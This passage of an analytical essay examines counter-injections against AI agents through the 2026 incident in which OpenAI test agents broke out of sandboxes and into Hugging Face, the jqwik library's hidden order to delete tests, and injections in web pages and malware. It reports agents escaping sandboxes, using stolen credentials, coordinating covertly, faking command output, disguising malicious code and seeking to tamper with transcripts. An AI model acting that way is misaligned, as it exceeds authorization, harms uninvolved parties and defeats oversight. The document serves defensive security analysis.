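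Model providers and endpoint owners can stop an attack at less risk than the shop can. A provider that learns of a stolen key can cancel it, which stops every agent using the key, wherever it runs. The owner of an open server can close it to outsiders by changing one setting. The shop doesn't know who they are, but it could try to reach them through the planted text, because the agent sends everything it reads to the model. A short note saying that someone is using the model server in an attack, with a contact address, would arrive in the laboratory's request data with the rest of the prompt. Someone who leaves a server open to the internet may never read its logs, and the attacker might see the note too, but the note wouldn't harm the clinic, the household or the laboratory.

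## The Hugging Face intrusion and the risk of striking the wrong party

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They worked partly from a container that an uninvolved customer of a cloud provider had set up. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but it took another week for anyone to identify them as OpenAI's. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

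Hugging Face, OpenAI and an independent team all published detailed accounts of the intrusion. They describe how Hugging Face closed the holes, revoked credentials and rebuilt machines without striking back. The accounts contain enough detail to work out whom a counterstrike would have hit.

### How OpenAI's agents got in

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a vulnerability in a program and must exploit it to capture a flag. In its incident report, OpenAI says it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet.

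Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited with the vulnerability the agent receives. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

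The sandboxes shared a store of software packages called Artifactory. The agents discovered they could create folders in it and use the folder names as messages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

Flaws in Artifactory also gave the agents a way onto the internet. On 9 July, they took over an application that required no password. A customer of the cloud provider Modal was running it for CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. According to OpenAI, the agents gained full control of the customer's container and used it as a launchpad. They also stored files in a stranger's account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed online. One agent found 14 such credentials in a single public dataset.

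Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return its own files. That afternoon, the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's machines, and within 13 hours they had administrator access in several clusters. A script on each captured machine checked a public dataset on Hugging Face's site every five seconds, ran any new commands it found there and uploaded the results, so the agents never connected to the machines directly.

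### What Hugging Face could know

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes agents moving through the company's systems over a weekend and dates the detection to "earlier this week". The table lists the main events. Its last column is an inference from the published accounts, since Hugging Face hasn't published a list of suspects.

| Date | What happened | Whom Hugging Face could reasonably suspect |
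|---|---|---|
| 11–12 July | Agents used exposed credentials and uploaded malicious datasets | The account holders, or someone using their credentials |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off and contacted Modal | Modal's customer, or someone who had taken over the container |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, with the operator and the model unknown | Criminals, a state, or a testing firm that had strayed out of scope |
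| 17 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | The same groups |
| 20 July | OpenAI reported credentials it had found, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them | OpenAI |

The early evidence pointed to innocent people, partly because the agents were trying to get past security checks. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that chose one stolen credential over another because its owner's account looked more established. After Hugging Face blocked several of another agent's proxies, that agent planned to try some that might look like home internet connections. If that had worked, the logs would have contained the addresses of ordinary households. An agent with access to a private code repository labelled a malicious change as temporary network diagnostics, which could have made an employee look responsible.

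The logs also contained evidence that correctly pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI reports that the name of its Artifactory server turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, and Wijk and colleagues mention that Hugging Face rejected some early requests as automated because they came from an OpenAI server. But a server's name doesn't identify who controls it. The evidence also included the Modal container, whose owner was a victim, so an investigator could reasonably have concluded that someone had hijacked both the container and OpenAI's server.

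Hugging Face was also wrong about the model. In its disclosure, it considered a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules and an open model without restrictions. In fact, a developer was running its own models with some of the safeguards off.

Even OpenAI didn't know that the attackers were its own agents. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to reach other systems, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. The staff took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed cyber evaluations two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company failed to act on several such warnings. If Hugging Face had asked on 14 July whether the attackers were OpenAI's,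 an honest employee might well have answered no.

On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to an "AI agent framework". That day, while investigating a separate alert from its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at Organization 1. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. The companies then identified the source by comparing the server name and the Organization 1 account, evidence that neither could interpret alone, and OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

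The motive remained unclear even after the operator was known. Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn how the test was scored and about 30% as mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. The researchers didn't check the classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap.

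### Suppose Hugging Face had planted a counterstrike

Suppose Hugging Face had placed a decoy like Mantis among its internal services, with text telling any agent that exploited it to download and run a file. Suppose also that the agents had obeyed. The second assumption is optimistic, because newer models often recognise such text and nobody tested it on OpenAI's research model.

An agent would probably have found the decoy on 11 or 12 July, at least eight days before either company knew whose agents they were. The planted text would have gone back to a model running at OpenAI, and the model would have chosen which of several machines to run the file on.

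The easiest choice was a captured Hugging Face server, where the agents were already running commands. The file would have opened a connection from Hugging Face to itself. Mantis counts a counterstrike as successful if a test command runs, so it would have counted this as capturing the attacker. If an automatic response had then wiped the machine, it would have damaged Hugging Face's own service.

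The Modal container was the most likely outside victim. The agents had full control of it and it had open internet access, so a connection from it back to Hugging Face would probably have worked. Restricting the trap to Hugging Face's own network would not have protected the container's owner. OpenAI reports that the agents used stolen credentials to join the container to Hugging Face's virtual private network, so it could have looked like an internal machine.

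A counterstrike was less likely to work in the OpenAI sandboxes because they blocked direct connections to the internet. The agents could fetch files through Artifactory, but a remote connection would have needed a route out. On 13 July, the agents became able to run commands on Artifactory. If they had run the file there, Hugging Face would have gained access to a server inside OpenAI's research network, and OpenAI's staff would have found an unknown outsider on a server their own agents had already broken into.

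A counterstrike could also have destroyed the best evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on the launchpad. If the trap had deleted or restarted that container, those logs might have disappeared. Hugging Face retrieved them during what it calls its "counter-intervention". It is unclear from the summary that Schneier quotes whether the company collected them itself or received them from Modal or its customer. If it collected them without permission, it entered a third party's machine.

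The case for a counterstrike is that Hugging Face was losing badly. The agents worked through a weekend, and their access grew within hours. But stopping the software on one machine would not have stopped 700 agents that shared credentials and instructions. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access on 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day.

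An ordinary canary, such as a fake key that sets off an alert, could have helped earlier. The agents collected passwords and keys wherever they could, so one of them might well have picked up a fake key on Saturday. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. An alert that fast on Saturday would have given staff a chance to act before the agents reached several clusters, and it would have affected nobody outside the company.

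### What a trap might have done to the agents

Suppose instead that Hugging Face had installed a tarpit. The models ran at OpenAI, so OpenAI would have paid for the tokens. If each of the 700 agents had processed 10 million tokens, as in the earlier example of a hundred folder listings, the total would have been 7 billion tokens, or $7,000 at a hypothetical $1 per million. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's model credits just to investigate the incident, so a $7,000 bill would hardly have deterred the company, which might not have noticed it.

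Some of the burden would have fallen on Hugging Face or the Modal customer. The agents often ran their commands on Hugging Face's captured servers, so searching an endless folder tree could have used up Hugging Face's own processing capacity. If they had searched it from the Modal container, Modal would presumably have billed the customer for the computing time.

The tarpit could still have delayed the agents. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, so they might have kept opening folders for longer. But the agents also warned each other. In one experiment, an agent tried to force its container to restart and went silent. Over the next ten minutes, others posted messages telling everyone not to repeat the test. A tarpit that caught one agent might therefore have been much less effective against the rest.

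The message board could also have spread a counterstrike, because agents posted programs there and ran each other's code. One program let an agent fake the output of its own commands, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain such fakes. If an agent had mistaken Hugging Face's trap file for a useful tool and posted it, other agents could have run it in places unconnected to the attack. The file could easily have lost any sign of where it came from, since the board had no way to verify who had written a message until 13 July, when agents introduced cryptographic signatures after one accidentally impersonated another.

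Some evidence suggests that the threat of detection made these agents more deceptive. They wrongly believed that a scoring system would read their transcripts, and at least a fifth of them showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. They were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. A visible trap might have led them to hide from Hugging Face as well, although the incident doesn't test that.

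The incident also gives reason to doubt that a refusal string would have worked. Such strings rely largely on a provider's checks, and OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test. But OpenAI doesn't say whether checks on other subjects, such as biology, were still running, and refusals learned in training could have stopped some agents anyway.

### Responders whose own models refused

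Hugging Face's responders ran into refusals although nobody had planted anything to cause them. They first used leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis required them to submit real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The company says these guardrails couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, so the stolen credentials and the attackers' data also stayed in-house.

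This is a first-hand account, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't name the providers or give the number of blocked requests. Wijk and colleagues separately met the same obstacle while studying the same attack. Their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol initially ran into OpenAI's cyber classifiers. OpenAI then gave them special access to a version without these classifiers, which they describe as crucial to their work. Hugging Face got around the obstacle with a model it could run itself.

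The delay seems to have been small. Hugging Face estimates that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. But Hugging Face has the staff and hardware to run a large model. A small company might have had to wait for a provider's approval or read the logs by hand. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack, and says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

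If the agents had read a planted refusal string, it could have ended up in the logs that the responders' models had to analyse. The commercial models were already refusing, and the string would have given them another reason to do so. Even GLM-5.2, run in-house, might have stopped. In the worst case, the string would have halted the investigation without stopping the intruding agents, whose safeguards were partly off.

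### Intruders whose owners meant no harm

OpenAI's agents don't fit any of the three groups of innocent people described at the start. They had no permission to be in Hugging Face's systems, so they weren't benign agents, and Mantis would have been right to treat them as intruders. But OpenAI didn't know about the attack and didn't want to harm Hugging Face.

The agents' owner meant no harm, but one agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorized only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Still, the agents took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines.

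OpenAI's agents also used strangers' accounts on other occasions. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file during a training run used a Hugging Face credential exposed online. On 26 May, other agents found six such credentials and used them to create a repository. One then set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that activity to the July attack. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, and described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular as separate.

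Other developers' agents have caused incidents too. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in cases involving other companies' agents, but don't say whom those agents affected. The WorkOS break-in, in which a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from a benchmark, shows that the problem isn't limited to the developers of leading models.

These cases show that a defender can't infer a hostile owner from an agent's hostile behaviour. OpenAI's agents stole credentials, hid their activity and set up remote control of the servers, as a criminal's agents would have done. The cases don't establish what share of intruding agents have harmless owners. They probably overstate it, because criminals are less likely than companies to report their own agents' intrusions.

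A warning helps these owners more than a counterstrike does. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and removed the agents' accounts within hours of its 19 July alert. If someone at Hugging Face had recognised the server name earlier and sent it to OpenAI's security staff, the staff might have looked for the agents sooner. The message would have had to include evidence from the logs, because the staff knew that test agents had broken into Artifactory but had not connected them with Hugging Face.

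### How a strike could escalate

A counterstrike against the wrong party could start a larger conflict. That would take at least three steps, and the evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

There is good evidence that agents react to obstacles and to planted text. In *Say Shibboleth*, agents that recognised an injection told their operators about it. In July, some agents looked for new proxies when Hugging Face blocked them, while others that lost access waited or told the board that a credential had stopped working. An agent that thought someone "reckless or malign" had overwritten its files planned to change them back at once, but it was responding to interference on the message board, not to a defender. None of these cases shows an agent attacking a defender harder because of a counter-injection.

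An organization struck by mistake might retaliate. The July incident doesn't show how likely this is, because Hugging Face didn't strike. Both companies seem to have acted with restraint. When OpenAI found an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory on 5 July, it took the server offline, saved its contents and reported the flaw to the software's maker. After Hugging Face discovered its own intruder, it contacted Modal and law enforcement. But OpenAI was already a customer of Hugging Face, and both had reputations to protect. A company that found a stranger's remote connection in its network would have fewer reasons to trust the stranger's explanation.

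The number of agents could make a mistake look deliberate. If hundreds of agents had run the same planted file, OpenAI might have seen hundreds of connections to Hugging Face within a few hours, which would have looked to an investigator like a coordinated break-in.

Retaliation might not need a human decision. Mantis's designers suggested that an automated server could take over a captured machine. If a defender used an AI agent for that job, the agent could read a counter-injection planted by the machine's owner and run the owner's code. Each company's system would then attack the other's while both security teams believed they were defending themselves. This scenario is hypothetical and requires both sides to use automatic counterstrikes.

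Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, before anyone had correctly identified the operator. There is no sign in the accounts that this led to action against the wrong party. If Hugging Face had also reported that it had captured the attacker's machine, investigators might have started with the owner of the Modal container.

Schneier asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had carried out the same attack, and concludes that it "would be an international crisis". This thought experiment is not evidence of how a government would respond, but his conclusion is plausible because the reaction would depend on who people thought was responsible, and for eleven days after the first recorded action nobody knew who was.

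Small risks can add up when traps act automatically. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one counterstrike in five hits an uninvolved company, one such company in 50 retaliates, and one retaliation in 20 draws in a government. The chance per counterstrike is 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000, so 10,000 counterstrikes a year would produce about two disputes involving a government. A human check before each counterstrike could make hitting an uninvolved company less likely, but Hugging Face's staff would have needed nine days to identify the right target in the attack that started running commands on 11 July.

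Defenders can also infer the wrong country from the software used in an attack. Chinese and North Korean state hackers use ARTEX, but so do security researchers. The AI model is no more reliable as evidence, since an American company's models carried out this attack and Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate it.

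## jqwik 1.10.0, a software library that told coding agents to delete code

Johannes Link, a German programmer, is the sole developer of jqwik, a free library for testing Java programs. On 25 May 2026 he released version 1.10.0, which prints an order to ignore earlier instructions and delete every jqwik test and the related code. People watching a terminal never see the order, but coding agents do. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, the agents Link targeted were working with permission, because their users had downloaded jqwik and were running it on their own computers.

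With jqwik, a developer states a rule, for example that sorting a list never changes its length, and the library tries many generated inputs to find one that breaks it. Users therefore write the tests themselves, building on Link's library.

### From a routine update to the agent's prompt

Java projects list the outside libraries they need, and a build tool such as Maven downloads them from Maven Central, a public registry. Many teams also use Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes an update whenever a new version appears. Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, received jqwik 1.10.0 through Dependabot and found the instruction to delete code two days after the version was released. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) points out that a project can also receive jqwik without having chosen it, because one of its other libraries may depend on it.

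When someone runs the project's tests, Maven starts jqwik, which prints the instruction to delete code between the count of completed tests and the heading for the results. It then sends a code that makes a terminal erase the line, similar to the trick Mantis uses to hide text from people. The instruction disappears before anyone can read it, so a developer who runs the tests by hand to check the new version sees a normal report.

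Software that records output instead of displaying it keeps the sentence. This includes companies' automated test servers, the test panels in many code editors, and the harnesses of coding agents. If a developer asks an agent to repair a failing build, the harness runs the tests, captures everything they print and adds it to the model's prompt. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) notes that test output is what an agent reads for this kind of job.

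### What the agents did with it

In the best-documented case, the agent refused to follow the instruction. According to Batllet's report to Anthropic, recounted in *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker* (Crosley, 2026), Claude Code flagged the line the first time it ran the tests, before it did anything else. The agent, running on Opus 4.7, left the files alone, traced the line to its source inside the jqwik file, and saved a note so that later sessions would recognise it. Snyk says instead that Batllet spotted the line in his build logs. If Batllet's report is right, the agent warned him about text that his terminal would have hidden.

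One refusal is weak evidence that agents would usually refuse, since agents that obeyed such a line 19 times in 20 would still refuse it in one session out of 20. The *Say Shibboleth* tests, in which current models recognised a similarly blunt injection, are more informative, but they used hacking agents, and a coding agent on a small or older model might do worse. Crosley advises teams to test their own combination of model and harness.

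Some reports say that agents did obey. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik's May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* describes developers whose tests disappeared, and Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, a Romanian article, says that several agents removed important files. Both relay coverage by The Register, a technology news site, so they aren't independent evidence, and neither identifies a developer who lost anything. The Executive Brief also lists complaints on jqwik's GitHub page, including one whose title blames embedded malware for destroying months of work, but the title alone doesn't prove the loss. A developer who had saved the project in version control could have restored the tests in minutes, so a loss that large would require both an agent that obeyed and a project with no saved history.

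Snyk judged the real impact to be limited. It sells tools for checking dependencies, so it had no commercial reason to play the incident down. The documented harm is small. Batllet took the library apart to check whether someone had tampered with it, then removed it from his project. A co-maintainer of pgjdbc, which connects Java programs to PostgreSQL databases, said he would look elsewhere for this kind of testing.

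An agent that obeyed could still have done damage beyond the deletion. Developers often call in an agent because a test is failing. If the agent deleted that test, it might report that the build now passes, and the developer might release the bug that the test had caught.

### What Link changed

Batllet opened a GitHub issue on the morning of 27 May. Rather than asking Link to remove the feature, he suggested documenting it, putting it behind a setting, or replacing the instruction with a harmless one. Link first wanted to know whether he was dealing with a person or a chatbot, according to OSnews' *Open source project contains hidden instruction for “AI” agents*. After other people called the instruction childish and possibly illegal, Link invited them to sue him for his "openly communicated resistance".

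The issue closed about five hours after it opened, once the user guide had a paragraph explaining the behaviour. According to TechSpot, Link then told reporters by email that he was receiving threats "from many sides" and would not comment further until he had consulted a lawyer. By Friday 29 May he had released version 1.10.1 and told users in the release notes to stop using 1.10.0, according to Gizmodo's account in Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection*.

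| | Version 1.10.0 | Version 1.10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent reads | An order to delete all jqwik tests and code | A ban on use by AI agents, and an order to ignore jqwik's test results |
| On an interactive terminal | Disappears at once | Stays visible unless the user chooses to hide it |
| In captured output | Present | Present |
| Worst likely result if an agent obeys | The user loses tests | The agent overlooks a real failure |

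Gizmodo describes the new setting as a way to turn the message off, but Crosley says that it only restores the erasing and that the message is still output on every run. Snyk also describes the setting as controlling the hiding. If Crosley is right, a user who turns the setting on to get rid of the message brings back the behavior of 1.10.0, in which only the agent can read the text.

Version 1.10.1 is a clear improvement. It deletes nothing, and its message begins by addressing AI agents, so a human reader can tell whom it is for. But it still misdirects agents by ordering them to ignore test results. Suppose an agent changes how a shop calculates tax, and a jqwik test then fails. An agent that followed the order would disregard the failure and might tell the developer that the change is fine. The deletion in 1.10.0 would at least have appeared in the list of changed files, but an ignored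 failure would not, and a developer who lets an agent run the tests may not read the raw output.

Projects that pinned jqwik to version 1.10.0 keep running that version until someone changes it. The advice to stop using it is in the release notes, which their developers may never read.

### Why dependency checks miss it

Programmers call software like this protestware because its author uses it to make a political or moral point to the people who run it. *protestware for coding agents* gives a short history. Some authors withdrew their packages, as with left-pad in 2016. In January 2022, colors and faker went into endless loops, and two months later node-ipc began overwriting files on computers with Russian or Belarusian network addresses. Other packages that spring only printed anti-war banners.

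jqwik is closest to the banners, because its own code deletes nothing. The banners, however, were for people to see, and Link's line was for programs. The article calls it the first case of its kind its writer could find. It also has something in common with node-ipc. A network address is a poor guide to whether someone supports a war, and the presence of an agent is a poor guide to whether the person who wrote the tests wanted one.

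Security scanners look for signs such as installation scripts, network connections, file writes and disguised code, but Link added a 68-character sentence and an instruction to print it. Many companies also check where a package came from, to catch attackers who steal a developer's account, but jqwik 1.10.0 passes because Link wrote it and published it through his normal process. Crosley adds that the common precaution of recording a file's fingerprint and refusing any other version doesn't help when the official file contains the sentence.

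Besides test output, agents read other text written by a dependency's authors, including error messages, warnings about outdated features, the description and README on a package's registry page, and comments in copied source files. A project with 300 dependencies lets 300 sets of authors write to its agents. If one package in 10,000 contained hostile text, an invented rate, such a project would have about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰) of including at least one. The risk rises with the number of packages, and an agent may encounter the hostile text every time it runs the tests.

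Snyk recommends running agents without write access while tests run. The restriction would have to last longer than that, because the agent reads the output and acts on it afterwards. Crosley argues that an agent unable to delete files outside its workspace couldn't have obeyed Link's order. That limit would stop many injections but probably not this one, because the tests are normally inside the workspace, where the agent needs permission to change them.

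Crosley's other suggestions fit the case better. He recommends treating build tool output with the same suspicion as a web page and scanning it for codes that erase text. Some legitimate programs use these codes to redraw progress bars, so a scanner would raise false alarms. He also recommends having a person review the agent's changes before they become part of the product. A reviewer would probably notice if an agent asked to fix one bug had deleted a folder of tests, and could restore them.

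### Link's reasons

Link had publicly opposed generative AI before the release. On his blog in November 2025, he argued that the technology is unethical and that a project is entitled to oppose it. *La polémique autour du « vibe coding » atteint un nouveau sommet* summarises a long essay in which he describes harm to science, education, creativity, democracy and the environment. His complaints include energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and the handling of intellectual property. He concludes that these harms cancel out any benefits.

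The 1.10.0 release notes listed, among the breaking changes, that Link strongly discouraged using jqwik with coding agents. As Snyk writes, the notes did not mention the hidden line he had added to back up this rule.

According to the user guide, jqwik erases the line to avoid disturbing human readers. In a follow-up post quoted by The Executive Brief, Link said the reason was that he did not want to see the line himself. The code lends some support to his claim of openness, because he named the method that prints the line "printMessageForCodingAgents" and left it in the public source.

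The Executive Brief reports that jqwik's developer argued he meant the order to remove only what AI agents had added, or at least to make jqwik unsafe for them to use. He also found it funny that supporters of generative AI would complain about someone destroying people's work, presumably because AI companies built their models from other people's writing and code without asking. Some readers share that grievance, but it is against the companies, and the tests belonged to Batllet.

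Supporters add that whoever runs the agent is responsible. OSnews argues that people who let an AI tool bring in someone else's code without knowing what the code does have themselves to blame. A reader on Slashdot says that an agent that would obey such a line would also hand over passwords to anyone who asked, so Link exposed a weakness without exploiting it. This argument applies best to a developer who gives an agent unrestricted access to valuable files and keeps no backups. It is a weaker defence of what Link wrote, because a harmless request would test equally well whether agents obey strangers, as Batllet had suggested.

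Another Slashdot reader recalled a better example. Someone who published a private collection of Ubuntu software noticed that strangers were installing from it, and added a package that changed the strangers' desktop wallpaper to a warning against using untrusted sources, which taught them the lesson without causing them any loss.

### The objections

Hiding the message drew some of the sharpest criticism. Crosley argues that someone who wants to discourage people from using agents has no reason to hide the message from people. Link's defenders can reply that the source was public and the rule was in the release notes, but few developers read a testing library's source before accepting an update, and nothing in the release notes suggested that ignoring the rule could lead to their tests being deleted. HD Moore, chief executive of the security company runZero and a veteran of open-source software,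 was familiar with earlier protests that destroyed data. He told reporters that this one "just seems mean" because it hid the message and would probably also have deleted tests written by the user.

Batllet objected that an agent has no interests of its own, so the harm falls on the person whose work it destroys. Link wanted to affect agents, but he could only do so by threatening something that belonged to a person. The order made no exception for tests written by hand and didn't tell agents to warn the user first. If Link meant to remove only what agents had added, he didn't write that, and a model can't reliably tell a person's tests from another agent's.

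The rule also didn't account for many of the people it affected. Someone who gets jqwik through another library may never have heard of Link. A team member who has never used an agent might agree with Link's essay and spend years writing jqwik tests by hand, then lose them when a colleague runs an agent on the shared code. A manager may have introduced the agent without asking either of them.

Link published jqwik under the Eclipse Public License, an open-source licence that doesn't restrict the tools people use with it, so his rule against agents was a request. Crosley compares the friendlier reading of the case to robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. The comparison partly supports Link, since people do respect such requests without a legal duty to. But a robots.txt file does nothing to crawlers that ignore it.

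Critics on Slashdot said that Link could have put a file of instructions for AI agents in the project's repository, as other maintainers do. That would work for agents that contribute code to jqwik, but an agent that only runs the library may never open the repository. It does see the test output, so Link had a sensible reason to put his message there. He could have used it to ask agents to stop and tell their users about his rule. A cooperative agent would have passed his protest on to the person who could act on it, and an agent that mistrusted the message would have done no harm.

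### Users in place of intruders

Mantis injects its prompts only after an exploit, and Tracebit puts its strings where most employees have no reason to look. The jqwik instruction could reach any agent that read the output of a test run, which coding agents do routinely. Link wasn't defending a system against anyone, so practically all the agents his instruction could affect were benign.

A decoy sits on the defender's own network, which an intruder could have stayed out of. Link's instruction reached his users' laptops and build servers inside a package they had reason to trust, and their own agents would have carried it out with the permissions the users had given them.

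A company hides its decoys because an attacker who knows about them will avoid them. Link, however, wanted people with agents to avoid jqwik, so the line would have served him better if more of them had known about it. The controversy did more to promote his rule than the erased text could have, because Batllet and at least one other developer turned away from the library only after they found out about the line.

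The case was in some ways less serious than a counterstrike. Link gained no access to anyone's computer, and a team with version control could undo the damage. Users who read the release notes could have kept jqwik away from their agents or stayed on an earlier version, whereas the owner of a hijacked server gets no such notice of a counterstrike.

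## Planted text on public websites and in shared code

jqwik's hidden line could reach any agent that ran the library's tests. Text on a public web page can reach agents of every kind, and on a page that everyone reads, nearly all the agents it affects are benign. One page may do little harm. But if enough website owners and programmers plant text for agents, developers may have to make all agents more suspicious of what they read, and people who never encounter a trap would bear some of the cost.

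### Injections on live web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and reviewed the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected computers, raised the total to 15,387.

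Eight affected pages in a million is very few, although the true number is higher because the search missed text in images, most text in other languages, unfamiliar wording, and pages that show an injection only to AI visitors. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents, but of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

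The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | What the text typically asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | No reuse of a profile, no training on the page |
| Exposing AI visitors | 3,096 | A certain word in the reply |
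| Unclear | 2,632 | A new task with no obvious aim |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Praise, citations or a good review |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | The system's hidden instructions or passwords |

Between 4,093 and 7,189 injections (27% to 47% of the total) were meant to protect content or expose AI visitors, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The share meant to keep agents away may be larger. The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but website operators planted about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data on their own sites. An operator who tells visiting models to return random numbers probably wants scrapers, programs that copy web content in bulk, to leave.

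Few of the injections look like traps for hackers. The team counted 598 honeypot injections, such as instructions to contact an outside address, on only 41 pages. Another 157 were destructive commands, such as instructions to delete files or database tables.

Google searched the same archive and found a page with text meant to lure AI readers to a second page, which sends text without end. Any assistant that follows that text could enter this tarpit. Google reports that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or thousands.

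Most of these injections fail. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise 100 pages, each with a different injection, in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed it in 4.2% of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it. If these rates held for all pages, an agent reading pages at random would follow an injection about once every eight million pages. Real agents don't read at random, and the team found higher rates on sites for jobs, shopping and web hosting. The test didn't cover agents with tools, which could do more damage than spoiling a summary.

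### Malware written for AI scanners

Many companies now have a language model read a software package before they install it, and malware authors have begun planting text meant to mislead these models. In 2025 Koi, a security company, found such text in a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular code checker and contained a line telling any AI reader that the code was legitimate and tested. According to The Hacker News (2025), the package was uploaded in February 2024 and had almost 19,000 downloads. The download count doesn't show whether the line ever fooled a model.

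Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an unfinished program uploaded anonymously in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. The program contained text telling AI models to forget their instructions, act as a calculator and report that they had found no malware. Neither OpenAI's o3 nor GPT-4.1 followed these instructions. Check Point Research could only guess whether the program's author was serious.

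By June 2026, attackers were trying to make AI scanners refuse to answer. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) examines a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. The file began with text that resembled classified documents about weapons, followed by the malicious code. The text was meant to trigger a refusal, and a scanner that treats a missing answer as "nothing found" would then approve the package.

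Cohen gave the same file to several models through their chat websites, their APIs, Claude Code and a program running on a local computer. Claude's safeguards blocked the answer every time. Gemini's blocked it over the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the malicious code when the safeguard replaced its answer with a refusal. Cohen cautions that results will change as providers adjust their safeguards.

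The same month, attackers used a similar text in packages on PyPI, the registry for Python code. The security company Socket found 37 malicious files in 19 packages in a new wave of attacks called Hades (The Hacker News, 2026). According to SC Media, the attackers had infected legitimate bioinformatics tools, so a laboratory could have received the malware through software it already trusted. Socket's researchers say that ordinary detection methods still work and that the text is a practical trick against simple systems that rely on a language model first. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage saying that the trick works best when a tool feeds the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted.

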